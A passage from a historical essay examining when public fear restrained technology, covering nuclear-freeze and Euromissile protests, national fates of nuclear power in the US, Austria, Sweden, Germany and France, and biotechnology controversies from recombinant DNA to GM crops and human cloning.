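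The partial test ban of 1963 also removed much of the reason to protest. The historian Paul Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) how public attention to nuclear weapons collapsed after that year, although the danger remained. Some of Kennedy's advisers later thought he regretted not seeking a complete test ban once he learned how popular arms control was. But popularity might not have been enough, since he would still have had to win over ten more senators and get the Soviet Union to accept inspections.

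### The nuclear freeze campaign

Mass protest returned when relations with the Soviet Union worsened around 1980. Reagan took office in 1981 promising a large military build-up, and members of his administration spoke about fighting and surviving a nuclear war. Opponents united behind a simple proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on compliance. Because the proposed freeze was mutual, it avoided the weakness that had damaged Stevenson.

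In a New York Times/CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% of Americans favoured a nuclear freeze by the United States and the Soviet Union, but most opposed one if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger or if either side could cheat without detection. Both conditions were central to the political dispute. Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, while its supporters thought the two arsenals were roughly equal and that satellites could monitor much of the agreement. Someone who told a pollster they supported a freeze could therefore still be persuaded by Reagan to oppose the proposal before Congress.

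The nuclear freeze campaign began with resolutions at New England town meetings and spread quickly. In June 1982 as many as a million people attended a rally in New York. Wisconsin voters approved a freeze measure that September, and in November such measures passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them, failing only in Arizona. Overall about 60% voted in favour, though the measure passed with only 52% in California, where the Reagan administration campaigned against it. Voters were asking national leaders to seek a freeze, but the states had no power to stop warhead production themselves.

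Congress was more willing to support symbolic measures than to limit weapons. The House rejected a nuclear freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed a revised one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The resolution did not bind the president, and an amendment would have let the freeze lapse if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month, the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile carrying ten warheads. Some members voted for both, which let them support a popular idea without giving up the missile. The Senate set the freeze aside that October by 58 votes to 40.

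In 1984 the Democratic candidate, Walter Mondale, supported a freeze, but Reagan won 49 of the 50 states and 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters still supported a freeze, as the public had in 1982, at least 31% (72 + 59 − 100) must have favoured it and voted for Reagan, which would be more than half of his supporters. The economy was growing strongly, and many of these people presumably cared more about that. Reagan had also made the choice less stark in a televised speech that January, when he adopted a much friendlier tone towards the Soviet Union and called for reducing nuclear arsenals.

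### The missiles in Western Europe

The protests in Western Europe had a more immediate target, NATO's December 1979 decision to place 572 American missiles in five countries. NATO was responding to new Soviet missiles, and it offered to negotiate limits on both. Some of the American missiles could hit Soviet territory from West Germany and Britain, and many residents feared that the sites would be attacked in a war between the superpowers.

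In October 1983, more than a million people demonstrated across West Germany against the deployment of American nuclear missiles, and about half a million did so in The Hague. In Britain, women had been camping outside the base at Greenham Common since 1981. In British polls, opponents of the missiles often outnumbered supporters, but most people also wanted Britain to keep its own nuclear weapons. Labour, the main party opposed to the missiles, proposed giving up Britain's weapons as well. In the 1983 election, no major party offered to refuse the American missiles while keeping the British weapons.

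Governments that supported the missiles won the 1983 elections in both countries, though voters were also considering economic policy and many other issues. West Germany's parliament approved deployment on 22 November, and the first missile parts arrived the next day. The demonstrations, the largest in West Germany's history up to then, had not delayed the schedule. After the parts arrived, the Soviet Union walked out of the missile negotiations.

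The Netherlands was a partial exception. Its governing coalition depended on members of parliament who were uneasy about the missiles, and it postponed a decision until November 1985. It then agreed to accept them, but the superpowers agreed to abolish this type of weapon before the site was due to be ready. The protesters won only a delay, but a few wavering legislators gave them influence that larger crowds in West Germany did not have.

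### Did the protests bring about the arms treaties?

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, including those that had caused the protests in Europe. In 1991 they signed another treaty, START, which cut their long-range weapons. Historians and political scientists disagree about how much credit the protesters deserve.

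Jeffrey Knopf argues in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that the freeze campaign helped push Reagan into talks on long-range weapons. Reagan had criticised earlier arms treaties and was in no hurry to negotiate when he took office. He set out a proposal for the talks in May 1982, as the campaign neared its peak. In Knopf's account, activists can influence policy without deciding an election, for instance by strengthening critics in Congress or supplying ideas to officials who already want an agreement.

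Lawrence Wittner's *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) gives evidence that the antinuclear movement worried the White House. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the administration had seen the movement as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recalled Reagan saying in October 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons to the Soviet leader. Officials interviewed years later may exaggerate or misremember their motives, but McFarlane had little reason to flatter the protesters.

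David Meyer sees the movement's influence as more indirect. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), he describes how politicians took up the freeze and weakened it as they turned it into legislation. He later argued that protest led Western governments to make offers they did not expect the Soviet Union to accept. The best example is the "zero option" of November 1981, in which Reagan offered to cancel NATO's new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. The offer helped to reassure European voters, and Soviet leaders seemed likely to refuse it because they would have had to destroy missiles already in place, while NATO would only cancel ones it had not yet deployed. But Gorbachev eventually accepted the principle, and the United States could hardly reject its own proposal.

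The main alternative explanation is Gorbachev. He came to power in March 1985, wanted to reduce the burden of military spending, and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, including intrusive inspections. By then the freeze campaign had lost most of its momentum, and Reagan could not run for president again. Supporters of the missiles also argue that the INF Treaty was possible only because NATO's deployment gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for, so the protesters would have prevented the treaty if they had stopped the deployment.

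Reagan may also have changed his policy for his own reasons. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), traces Reagan's dislike of the weapons to long before the freeze campaign. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he changed course after a series of alarming events in late 1983, including a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for an attack. If so, Reagan's own fear of nuclear war influenced policy more than the public's did.

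The order of events helps separate these explanations. Gorbachev cannot explain the zero option, the start of talks in 1982 or Reagan's speech of January 1984, because all three came before he took power. Protest is a plausible cause of the first two, and the approaching election is a plausible cause of the third. But talks on both kinds of missile had collapsed by the end of 1983 despite the protests, and the treaties came only after the Soviet leadership changed. Public pressure therefore probably did more to prompt American offers than to produce the agreements.

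Public pressure may have restrained nuclear weapons more directly through Congress. In 1985, after years of lobbying by arms control groups, Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. The missile's expense also contributed to the limit, as did the administration's struggle to find a way of basing it that would survive a Soviet attack. Some of the strongest objections had come from residents and politicians in Nevada and Utah, where an earlier plan would have moved the missiles among thousands of shelters across the desert.

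## When did public fear stop nuclear power?

Public fear kept a finished reactor from opening in Austria and helped to close every reactor in Germany, but large protests in France changed very little. In the United States, usually cited as the clearest case, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident that supposedly ended the industry. Opponents of nuclear power had an advantage over opponents of nuclear weapons because a power station needs a site and a licence, which a court or local government can sometimes refuse.

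### The United States before and after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident frightened people across the country. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* gives dates that do not fit the many accounts that treat the accident as the end of American reactor building.

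| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 but only 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. They also cancelled 53 reactors before 1979, which was 43% of all cancellations up to 2003. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973.

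Majority opposition cannot explain the earlier fall in reactor orders either. In June 1976, Californians voted two to one against a measure that would have severely restricted nuclear power. Orders had already collapsed by that November, when voters in six other states rejected similar measures.

The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined the 100 reactors that utilities had cancelled by the end of 1982 and recorded the reasons given. Lower forecasts of electricity demand contributed to about half of the cancellations, and trouble raising money contributed to 44. Utilities cited changing regulations in 37 cases, but never as the only reason, and the loss of nuclear power's cost advantage in 18. State authorities forced another six cancellations by refusing permission. Many cancellations had several causes, so these figures overlap.

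Until 1973, utilities expected electricity demand to grow by about 7% a year, which would double it in ten years. After the oil crisis, growth fell to around 3%, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years. A utility that had ordered reactors to meet the faster growth no longer needed many of them. Koomey and Hultman report that utilities usually aim for 15–20% more generating capacity than their peak demand, but had 35% more by 1975.

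Reactors were also getting more expensive. Builders started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, then had to make changes during construction. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which hurt any company that had to borrow for years before it could sell electricity.

Slow demand and high interest rates affected coal plants too, but utilities cancelled only about 23,000 megawatts of coal and other fossil-fuel capacity in those years, compared with 110,000 megawatts of nuclear. The comparison is rough because it ignores how much of each the utilities had ordered, but it suggests that some of the trouble was specific to reactors. Reactors took longer to build, and their final cost was uncertain, partly because safety rules kept changing.

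The effects of protest and regulation are hard to separate because protest often worked through regulation. Opponents used licensing hearings and lawsuits to demand stricter rules, and delays made every plant more expensive. But operating experience also revealed safety problems that regulators would have had to address even without protests. Utilities also had a reason to blame regulators, since many were asking state commissions to let them charge customers for abandoned plants.

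The accident did set back reactors already under construction. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months, and required approved evacuation plans before a new plant could open. That rule gave local governments something close to a veto. Shoreham, on Long Island, is probably the clearest American case of public fear stopping a reactor. County officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and New York's governor supported them. The plant got its full licence in April 1989, but its owner shut it two months later under a deal with the state, and it never operated commercially.

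Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that Three Mile Island turned public opinion against nuclear energy and halted the growth of the American fleet. But the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, because utilities finished many they had already started. The argument is stronger for new orders, which might have recovered in the late 1980s without the accident. Koomey and Hultman doubt that orders would have recovered. A 1978 law had let independent companies compete to supply electricity, and investors who had to bear the risk of cost overruns themselves did not want reactors.

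### A finished reactor in Austria

In the 1960s Austria's main parties, unions and employers all supported nuclear power. Bayer reports in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* that in the early 1970s more than half of people in the region around the planned reactor at Zwentendorf favoured it, and over 30% were indifferent. Opposition grew from local groups, including conservative nature lovers and, later, communists. In 1976 the government organised public debates to reassure people, but opponents filled the halls and challenged the experts in front of reporters.

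The consensus broke in the summer of 1978, when the conservative opposition People's Party (ÖVP) said it supported nuclear power in principle but considered the safety questions unresolved. An election was due the next year. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority in parliament and could have opened the plant alone, but he did not want his party to take sole responsibility for it, so he called a referendum.

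On 5 November, 50.5% of Austrian voters opposed opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, though earlier polls had predicted a clear win for the other side. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the plant, which had cost $425 million, would have opened if some 15,000 people had voted the other way, according to the newspaper report *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*.

The result was so close that several things could have decided it. Days before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost. According to *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, published by the Austrian history museum hdgö, this made members of the ÖVP campaign harder against the plant. Bayer gives more weight to people who stayed at home. The ÖVP told its supporters to follow their conscience, and turnout was low in many of its strongholds, where most voters who favoured nuclear power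 had no party urging them to vote for it. Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, also concludes that the campaign indirectly became a contest between government and opposition.

But the protests had made the reactor controversial enough for the ÖVP to exploit. In Vorarlberg, where about 20,000 people had earlier demonstrated against a planned Swiss reactor across the border, 84% voted no.

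Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but voters did not punish Kreisky for wanting the reactor. The following May he won his party's best result since the war. Unions and Social Democrats kept looking for a way to revisit the decision, and in Bayer's account opinion moved towards opening the plant. An attempt to arrange a second referendum failed in 1985. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across Europe, which ended the attempts to open Zwentendorf.

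### Sweden's unfinished phase-out

The Centre Party's campaign against nuclear power helped to bring down the Swedish government in 1976, when the Social Democrats lost office after four decades in power. The Social Democrats resisted a referendum on nuclear power until the Three Mile Island accident, then agreed to one within days. Scheduling it for March 1980 kept the issue out of the September 1979 general election.

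All three options on the ballot included an eventual phase-out, so nobody could vote to keep nuclear power permanently. They differed mainly in speed. Sweden had six reactors running at the time. The first two options let it complete and use up to twelve, then close them as the need for electricity allowed. The second also included more public ownership. The third would have closed the existing six within ten years.

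The second option won 39.1% of the vote, the third 38.7% and the first 18.9%. In total, 58% of voters chose the first or second option, both of which meant doubling the number of reactors before reducing it. Parliament set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor.

By that year Sweden had closed two reactors, both at Barsebäck, within sight of Copenhagen, whose residents had long objected to them. In 2009 the government agreed to let companies replace old reactors. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, largely because the reactors were losing money, and the remaining six still produce about 30% of the country's electricity. The referendum probably discouraged companies from planning a thirteenth reactor. But later governments could decide for themselves what "as the need for electricity allowed" meant.

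### Germany from Wyhl to the last closure

In February 1975, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a village in a wine-growing area of south-west Germany. Bayer puts their number at more than 28,000. A court suspended construction, and the utility never built the plant. Protests spread to other sites with mixed results. About 100,000 people demonstrated at Brokdorf in 1981, but the reactor there opened in 1986, months after the Chernobyl accident.

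Opponents of nuclear power helped found Germany's Green party in 1980. Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation, with seats for any party that wins at least 5% of the vote, and in 1983 the Greens won 5.6%. This gave the Social Democrats a rival for younger left-wing voters. The Social Democrats had built reactors while in government, but in August 1986 they adopted a policy of closing them all within ten years.

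The two parties formed a government in 1998 and agreed a slower timetable with the utilities. A 2002 law banned new reactors and limited existing ones to about 32 years of operation. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's conservative-led government extended this by an average of 12 years.

The extension lasted only a few months. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Within days, Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest German reactors offline. Later that month, the Greens won more votes than any other left-wing party in Baden-Württemberg, and then took over the state's government from Merkel's party, which had held it for nearly six decades. By July, parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022.

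German reactors were undamaged and faced no comparable tsunami risk. Merkel, a physicist, said that Fukushima had changed her view of the risks, and the approaching state elections gave her another reason to act quickly. But her decision mostly restored the 2002 timetable. The accident could change policy so quickly because Germany already had a phase-out law to return to and a party that had campaigned for one for thirty years.

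After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government let the country's last three reactors run a few months longer. They closed on 15 April 2023.

Italy acted much faster after an accident. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, about 72% to 81% of voters supported each of three measures against nuclear power. The measures concerned the state's power to choose sites, payments to host towns, and the national utility's projects abroad, and none would have closed a reactor. Politicians nevertheless treated the vote as a rejection of nuclear energy, and Italy shut its last reactors by 1990. It had only a few, so closing them was far cheaper than closing Germany's would have been.

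### Why France kept building

France chose nuclear power quickly and with little public debate. When the 1973 oil crisis began, the country depended heavily on imported oil and had little fuel of its own. In March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a large reactor programme without a vote in parliament. The state-owned electricity company, EDF, could borrow with government backing and build many plants to similar designs.

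In July 1977, tens of thousands of opponents marched on the site of the experimental Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, where police used grenades and one demonstrator died. Opponents also went to court. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France, West Germany and the United States during the 1970s, so a shortage of lawsuits does not explain the French result. French judges rarely stopped construction, whereas German judges did so at several sites.

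The opponents' best chance came in 1981, when the Socialist François Mitterrand won the presidency after promising to reconsider the programme. He cancelled a planned plant at Plogoff in Brittany, where residents had fought it for years, but his government continued with most of the other planned plants. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* attributes the slight cut in the overall programme to expected overcapacity, not protest. The Socialists were divided over nuclear power, which both their Communist allies and the largest trade union supported.

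The programme's success then made it harder to oppose. Resources' *French Lessons* reports that France had little political resistance to nuclear power and some of the lowest electricity rates in Europe, at a time when American reactors were generally costly. French families who worried about accidents also stood to lose cheap power. The Greens won no seats in the National Assembly until 1997, when an alliance with the Socialists brought them into government. One result was the closure of Superphénix.

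### Did institutions decide, or officials?

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt attributed the different outcomes to the political systems that protesters faced. His *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared four democracies on two features. The first was how open the system was to new demands, which depends, for instance, on the number of parties and the legislature's independence from the government. The second was the government's capacity to carry out its chosen policies.

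| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Open to new demands | Sweden | United States |
| Closed to new demands | France | West Germany |

French opponents of nuclear power had little influence on nuclear policy and few ways to obstruct it once it was set. In West Germany, the main parties were also closed to opponents in the 1970s, but opponents could delay construction through state governments and independent courts. American opponents could both influence policy and delay construction, which tended to produce stalemate. In Sweden, parties took up the issue, and the government could then carry out a compromise.

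The sociologist James Jasper thought this gave too much credit to institutions and to protesters. His thesis, *The politics of nuclear energy in France, Sweden, and the United States*, concludes that anti-nuclear movements had little effect in all three countries. *Nuclear Politics* (Jasper 1990), the book based on the thesis, starts from the fact that these countries had very similar nuclear policies in 1973–74. Their institutions already differed then, so institutions alone cannot explain why the policies later diverged.

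Jasper looks instead at conflicts between officials who were enthusiastic about the technology and those who judged a reactor mainly by its cost. In France the enthusiasts kept control, while in the United States officials and utilities concerned with cost prevailed. Party disputes also changed what the argument was about. Americans debated nuclear power as part of their dispute over government and the free market, the French as part of the conflict between labour and capital, and Swedes as part of the contest between the Social Democrats and the other parties. A strong state like France's could have cancelled reactors as efficiently as it built them, so its strength does not explain why its officials wanted them.

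Kitschelt has a good reply to the point about timing, which is that openness to protest could hardly affect policy before there was much protest, and the movements grew large only after 1974. The main disagreement is over whether they then changed anything. For the United States, the record of reactor orders supports Jasper's account, since most of the collapse fits changes in demand and cost. Kitschelt's account works better for West Germany, where courts stopped particular reactors that the government wanted.

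Kolb tested both ideas on 18 democracies, using the share of planned or existing reactors that never ran or that closed before Chernobyl. This share was most strongly related to conflict among political leaders. It was also related to public opposition, but not to the strength of the protest movement. The openness of political institutions made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did once Kolb removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where opponents only had to prevent a first reactor. Governments there had spent little and could drop their plans cheaply. Where a programme was under way, opponents more often had to obstruct it, which open institutions made easier.

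Austria's case supports the emphasis on conflict among leaders. Bayer considers the country's political system closed by Kitschelt's definition, yet a split between two parties was enough to stop a finished plant.

These results are only suggestive. Leaders tend to be divided where the public is divided, and 18 countries are too few to show which division causes the other. Kolb's measure also seems to include planned reactors that utilities abandoned for economic reasons, so it would count some American cancellations caused by weak demand as victories for protesters.

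### Support came back

Opinion on nuclear power has since reversed in several countries. In Gallup's American polls, the share in favour rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. In an April 2023 poll for the German broadcaster ARD, 59% of Germans said closing the last reactors was wrong and 34% said it was right. Climate change and the loss of Russian gas had given people new reasons to want nuclear power, and younger adults had no memory of Chernobyl.

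Policy has followed public opinion only where the policy was easy to change. In 2023 Sweden replaced its target of fully renewable electricity with one that also allows nuclear power. Germany closed its reactors against the wishes of most people polled, because the law, the utilities' plans and the Greens' place in government all reflected earlier public opinion. Reopening the reactors would mean reversing demolition work and finding new staff and fuel.

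Building replacements is slower still. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* notes that a reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee entered service in 2016, 43 years after construction began. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had an easier option than building a new one. The reactor had closed in 2019 for financial reasons, and in 2024 the owner announced a plan to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres.

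## When did public fear restrain biotechnology?

Public fear has kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields since the late 1990s. It restrained American laboratories much less in the 1970s, when some genetic experiments stopped for months and then resumed under rules that were soon loosened. Its effect on human cloning is harder to judge. About nine in ten Americans thought cloning a person was wrong, and nobody is known to have done it, but Congress never passed a law against it.

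### A pause by scientists, then a moratorium by a city

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine genes from bacteria with genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a telephone call in which another biologist, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to reconsider. Pollack worried about *E. coli*, a bacterium that laboratories used for such work and that also lives in the human gut.

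Berg put off the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as adding resistance genes to bacteria that lacked that type of resistance, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Scientists complied voluntarily. In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with safeguards. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on their discussions. These ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4, and required higher levels for riskier experiments.

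The public had not asked for this pause, and few people outside biology knew of it. Wider alarm came later. Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers had paid little attention to recombinant DNA before Asilomar and then ran scare headlines. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, thought scientists had put their freedom at risk by restricting themselves. But the subject would probably have reached the newspapers anyway, because some biologists were worried enough to talk.

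Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and several of its own biology professors objected. In June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story on the dispute, and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) attributes his decision to take up the issue partly to his frequent quarrels with Harvard. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He also represented an industrial district whose residents had long complained that others decided where to put dangerous workplaces. At the hearings he asked why such a laboratory belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities.

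The council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, and The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* says the council later added three more months. Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The narrower version is more likely to be right, because Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, had campaigned against the laboratory and had no reason to understate its victory. If so, less risky experiments could have continued throughout.

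The council also set up a review board of residents, none of them an expert on recombinant DNA. The board heard scientists on both sides and recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead with safeguards. The council agreed unanimously, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* notes that even Vellucci voted for the ordinance. The ordinance banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines compulsory and created a city committee to oversee the universities.

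Accounts differ on how much this restrained anyone. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, wrote in 1981 that the board's recommendations did not differ substantially from the NIH guidelines. Scheffler thinks the recommendations were clearly stricter, and cites a letter in which David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that Cambridge forbade research that the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard, fearing delay, moved his gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory.

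### Why the alarm subsided

Several other towns and the states of Maryland and New York passed their own rules. A national law seemed close. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count 14 different bills on recombinant DNA between the NIH guidelines and the end of 1978. Democrats introduced all of them, and none passed.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the bills had lost momentum by the end of 1977. First, the NIH had widened the membership and duties of its advisory committee, which answered some complaints that biologists were policing themselves. Second, scientists had come to think the danger was smaller than they had feared. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss reported experiments suggesting that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* posed no danger to people. A meeting of infectious-disease experts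 found no evidence for the alleged hazards, and another study suggested that bacteria and higher organisms already exchanged genes in nature. Third, scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills and circulated reassuring reports as soon as they had them, sometimes in draft.

The people giving the reassurance wanted to do the research, so a sceptic could doubt them. But other scientists could repeat the experiments, and no outbreak followed as more laboratories took up the technique. The original fear was of a particular event, an engineered germ infecting people, and it became less plausible each year that the event did not happen.

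In June 1978 Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the strictest major bill, and five colleagues conceded that legislation was unlikely and asked the administration to use its existing powers instead. The revised guidelines of that December reserved a fifth of the seats on each institution's safety committee for members of the public, but lowered the required level of containment for almost all experiments. Compliance remained voluntary for private companies.

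By then recombinant DNA also had a use that anyone could understand. In September 1978 the Californian company Genentech announced that it had used engineered bacteria to make human insulin. Until then, diabetics had used insulin taken from animals. Spivak and colleagues suggest that such benefits, and the lack of demand for regulation, may have outweighed the ethical objections in Congress.

The benefit in Cambridge was jobs. The city had been losing factories for decades, and biotechnology companies wanted to move in from 1980 on. In June 1982, a technician at one of these companies, Biogen, had poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Yet when Biogen applied to expand that year, nobody came to the hearing to object. The head of another company recalled that Vellucci privately promised to "roast" him at the public hearing, "but don't worry I want you here".

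Marking the fiftieth anniversary of the hearings in June 2026, Cambridge Day credited them with leading to the city's biotechnology boom. Scheffler argues this more carefully. Neighbouring Somerville had no rules, and when a company proposed a laboratory there in 1981, some 200 residents came to question it and the city considered a ban. Cambridge had already been through that dispute, so investors knew what they would have to comply with. But Biogen's internal papers show that its American advisers considered being near MIT or Harvard of "key importance". The rules may have made Cambridge safer to invest in, but companies had a strong reason to go there anyway.

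### Genetically modified crops: one technology, two outcomes

American farmers began planting genetically modified soya and maize on a large scale in 1996. By 2004, modified varieties covered 85% of the country's soya fields. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop between late 1998 and May 2004, and its farmers still grow almost no modified crops except one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

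American and European opinion differed less than the outcomes did. In 2001 the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that 58% of Americans opposed introducing genetically modified food into the food supply and 26% were in favour, though it was already in much of what they ate. An ABC News poll that year found that 52% thought such food was unsafe and 93% wanted it labelled. *Public Attitudes About Specific S&T-Related Issues* describes Americans, Canadians and Europeans as similarly favourable towards biotechnology in general.

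European opinion also varied a lot by country and year. The Eurobarometer figures below, from *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2002* (Gaskell, Allum and Stares, 2003), show support for genetically modified food among people with a clear opinion.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 54% | 35% | 30% |
| United Kingdom | 67% | 47% | 63% |
| Spain | 80% | 70% | 74% |

Many accounts attribute Europe's reaction against genetically modified food to mad cow disease (BSE). British ministers had assured people for years that beef was safe. In March 1996 the government admitted that eating infected beef had probably given people a fatal brain disease. The first shipments of genetically modified American soya arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, and European regulators said the modified soya was safe too.

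But the interviews for the table's first column took place in October and November 1996, more than six months after the announcement, and two-thirds of Britons with an opinion still supported genetically modified food. BSE alone can't have turned them against it. It probably left people with little trust in official reassurance, so later events did more to reduce support. In August 1998 a scientist in Scotland, Árpád Pusztai, said on television that modified potatoes had harmed his rats. Other scientists strongly criticised the experiment, but by early 1999 British newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food".

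Supermarkets moved faster than governments. In 1996 two British chains began selling a cheap tomato purée, clearly labelled as made from genetically modified tomatoes, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans. In 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland removed modified ingredients from its own products, and the larger chains followed in 1999. A supermarket had little to gain from defending ingredients that its customers could not taste and that mainly helped farmers, and it risked losing nervous shoppers to a competitor. So a fairly small number of worried customers could change what everyone was offered. By 2002 British support had nearly recovered, but the supermarkets did not bring the ingredients back.

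In the United States, companies did not have to label genetically modified food, so shoppers could not easily notice or avoid it. As late as 2006, only about a quarter of Americans told the Pew Initiative that they had ever eaten any.

### How five governments stopped approvals

A company that wanted to sell a modified crop in the EU applied to one member state. If another objected, all the governments voted, and approval needed 62 of 87 weighted votes. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing ingredients. Together they had 30 votes, and 26 were enough to block an approval.

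The vote alone did not stop approvals, because the law required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to decide when governments were deadlocked. The Commission had approved a modified maize this way in January 1997, although most governments opposed it. Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize, and the European Parliament condemned the decision by 407 votes to 2. Parliament had just threatened to dismiss the Commission over its handling of BSE. After the 1999 declaration, the Commission chose not to force another approval for almost five years.

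European opponents only had to prevent a decision, but American opponents would have had to get a new law passed, because federal agencies approved crops under existing law without a vote in Congress. Research on American policy shows that even large majorities often fail to get a law they want.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. American farmers had lost most of their maize sales to the EU, and some saw the freeze as protection for European farmers. That may have been part of the motive in some countries, but several leading developers of modified crops were European companies. The EU also kept importing huge quantities of modified soya for animal feed and did not require labels on the meat, so fear restrained the crops people could see in a field or on a label much more than the ones they ate indirectly.

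In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the freeze had caused undue delay and that six countries' national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether the crops were safe. By then the new labelling rules were in force and the Commission had started approving imports again, so the ruling had little effect on what farmers planted. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation without showing a risk, and more than half of them did so for all or part of their territory.

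The European reaction also restrained American agriculture. In 2004, Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat because American and Canadian farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their whole harvest.

European worry about genetically modified food seems to have eased since, though much of the measured drop comes from a change in survey format. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 66% of people were worried about genetically modified organisms in food. In 2019, 27% named genetically modified ingredients among their main concerns, but that survey let people choose only a few concerns from a list. Just 21% of people in the 2019 survey had heard of gene editing in food, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point.

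The EU has now relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants. Its highest court had ruled in 2018 that they were subject to the same restrictions as other genetically modified crops. Member governments adopted a new regulation on 21 April 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026), and Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June. According to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026), plants whose changes conventional breeding could also have produced will be treated almost like ordinary crops. Plants with more extensive changes, including crops like those that alarmed Europeans in the 1990s, stay under the older, stricter law. OFI Magazine's *European Parliament passes landmark new genomic techniques regulation* adds that a two-year implementation period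 follows publication, so farmers are unlikely to benefit before the middle of 2028.

### Why Congress never banned human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult cell. Within days 87% of Americans told a Gallup poll that cloning humans would be bad for humanity, and 88% called it morally wrong. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a poll of 1,005 adults, 69% said the possibility scared them. Opinion had hardly moved by May 2004, when 88% again called human cloning morally wrong, as Lyons reports in *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue*.

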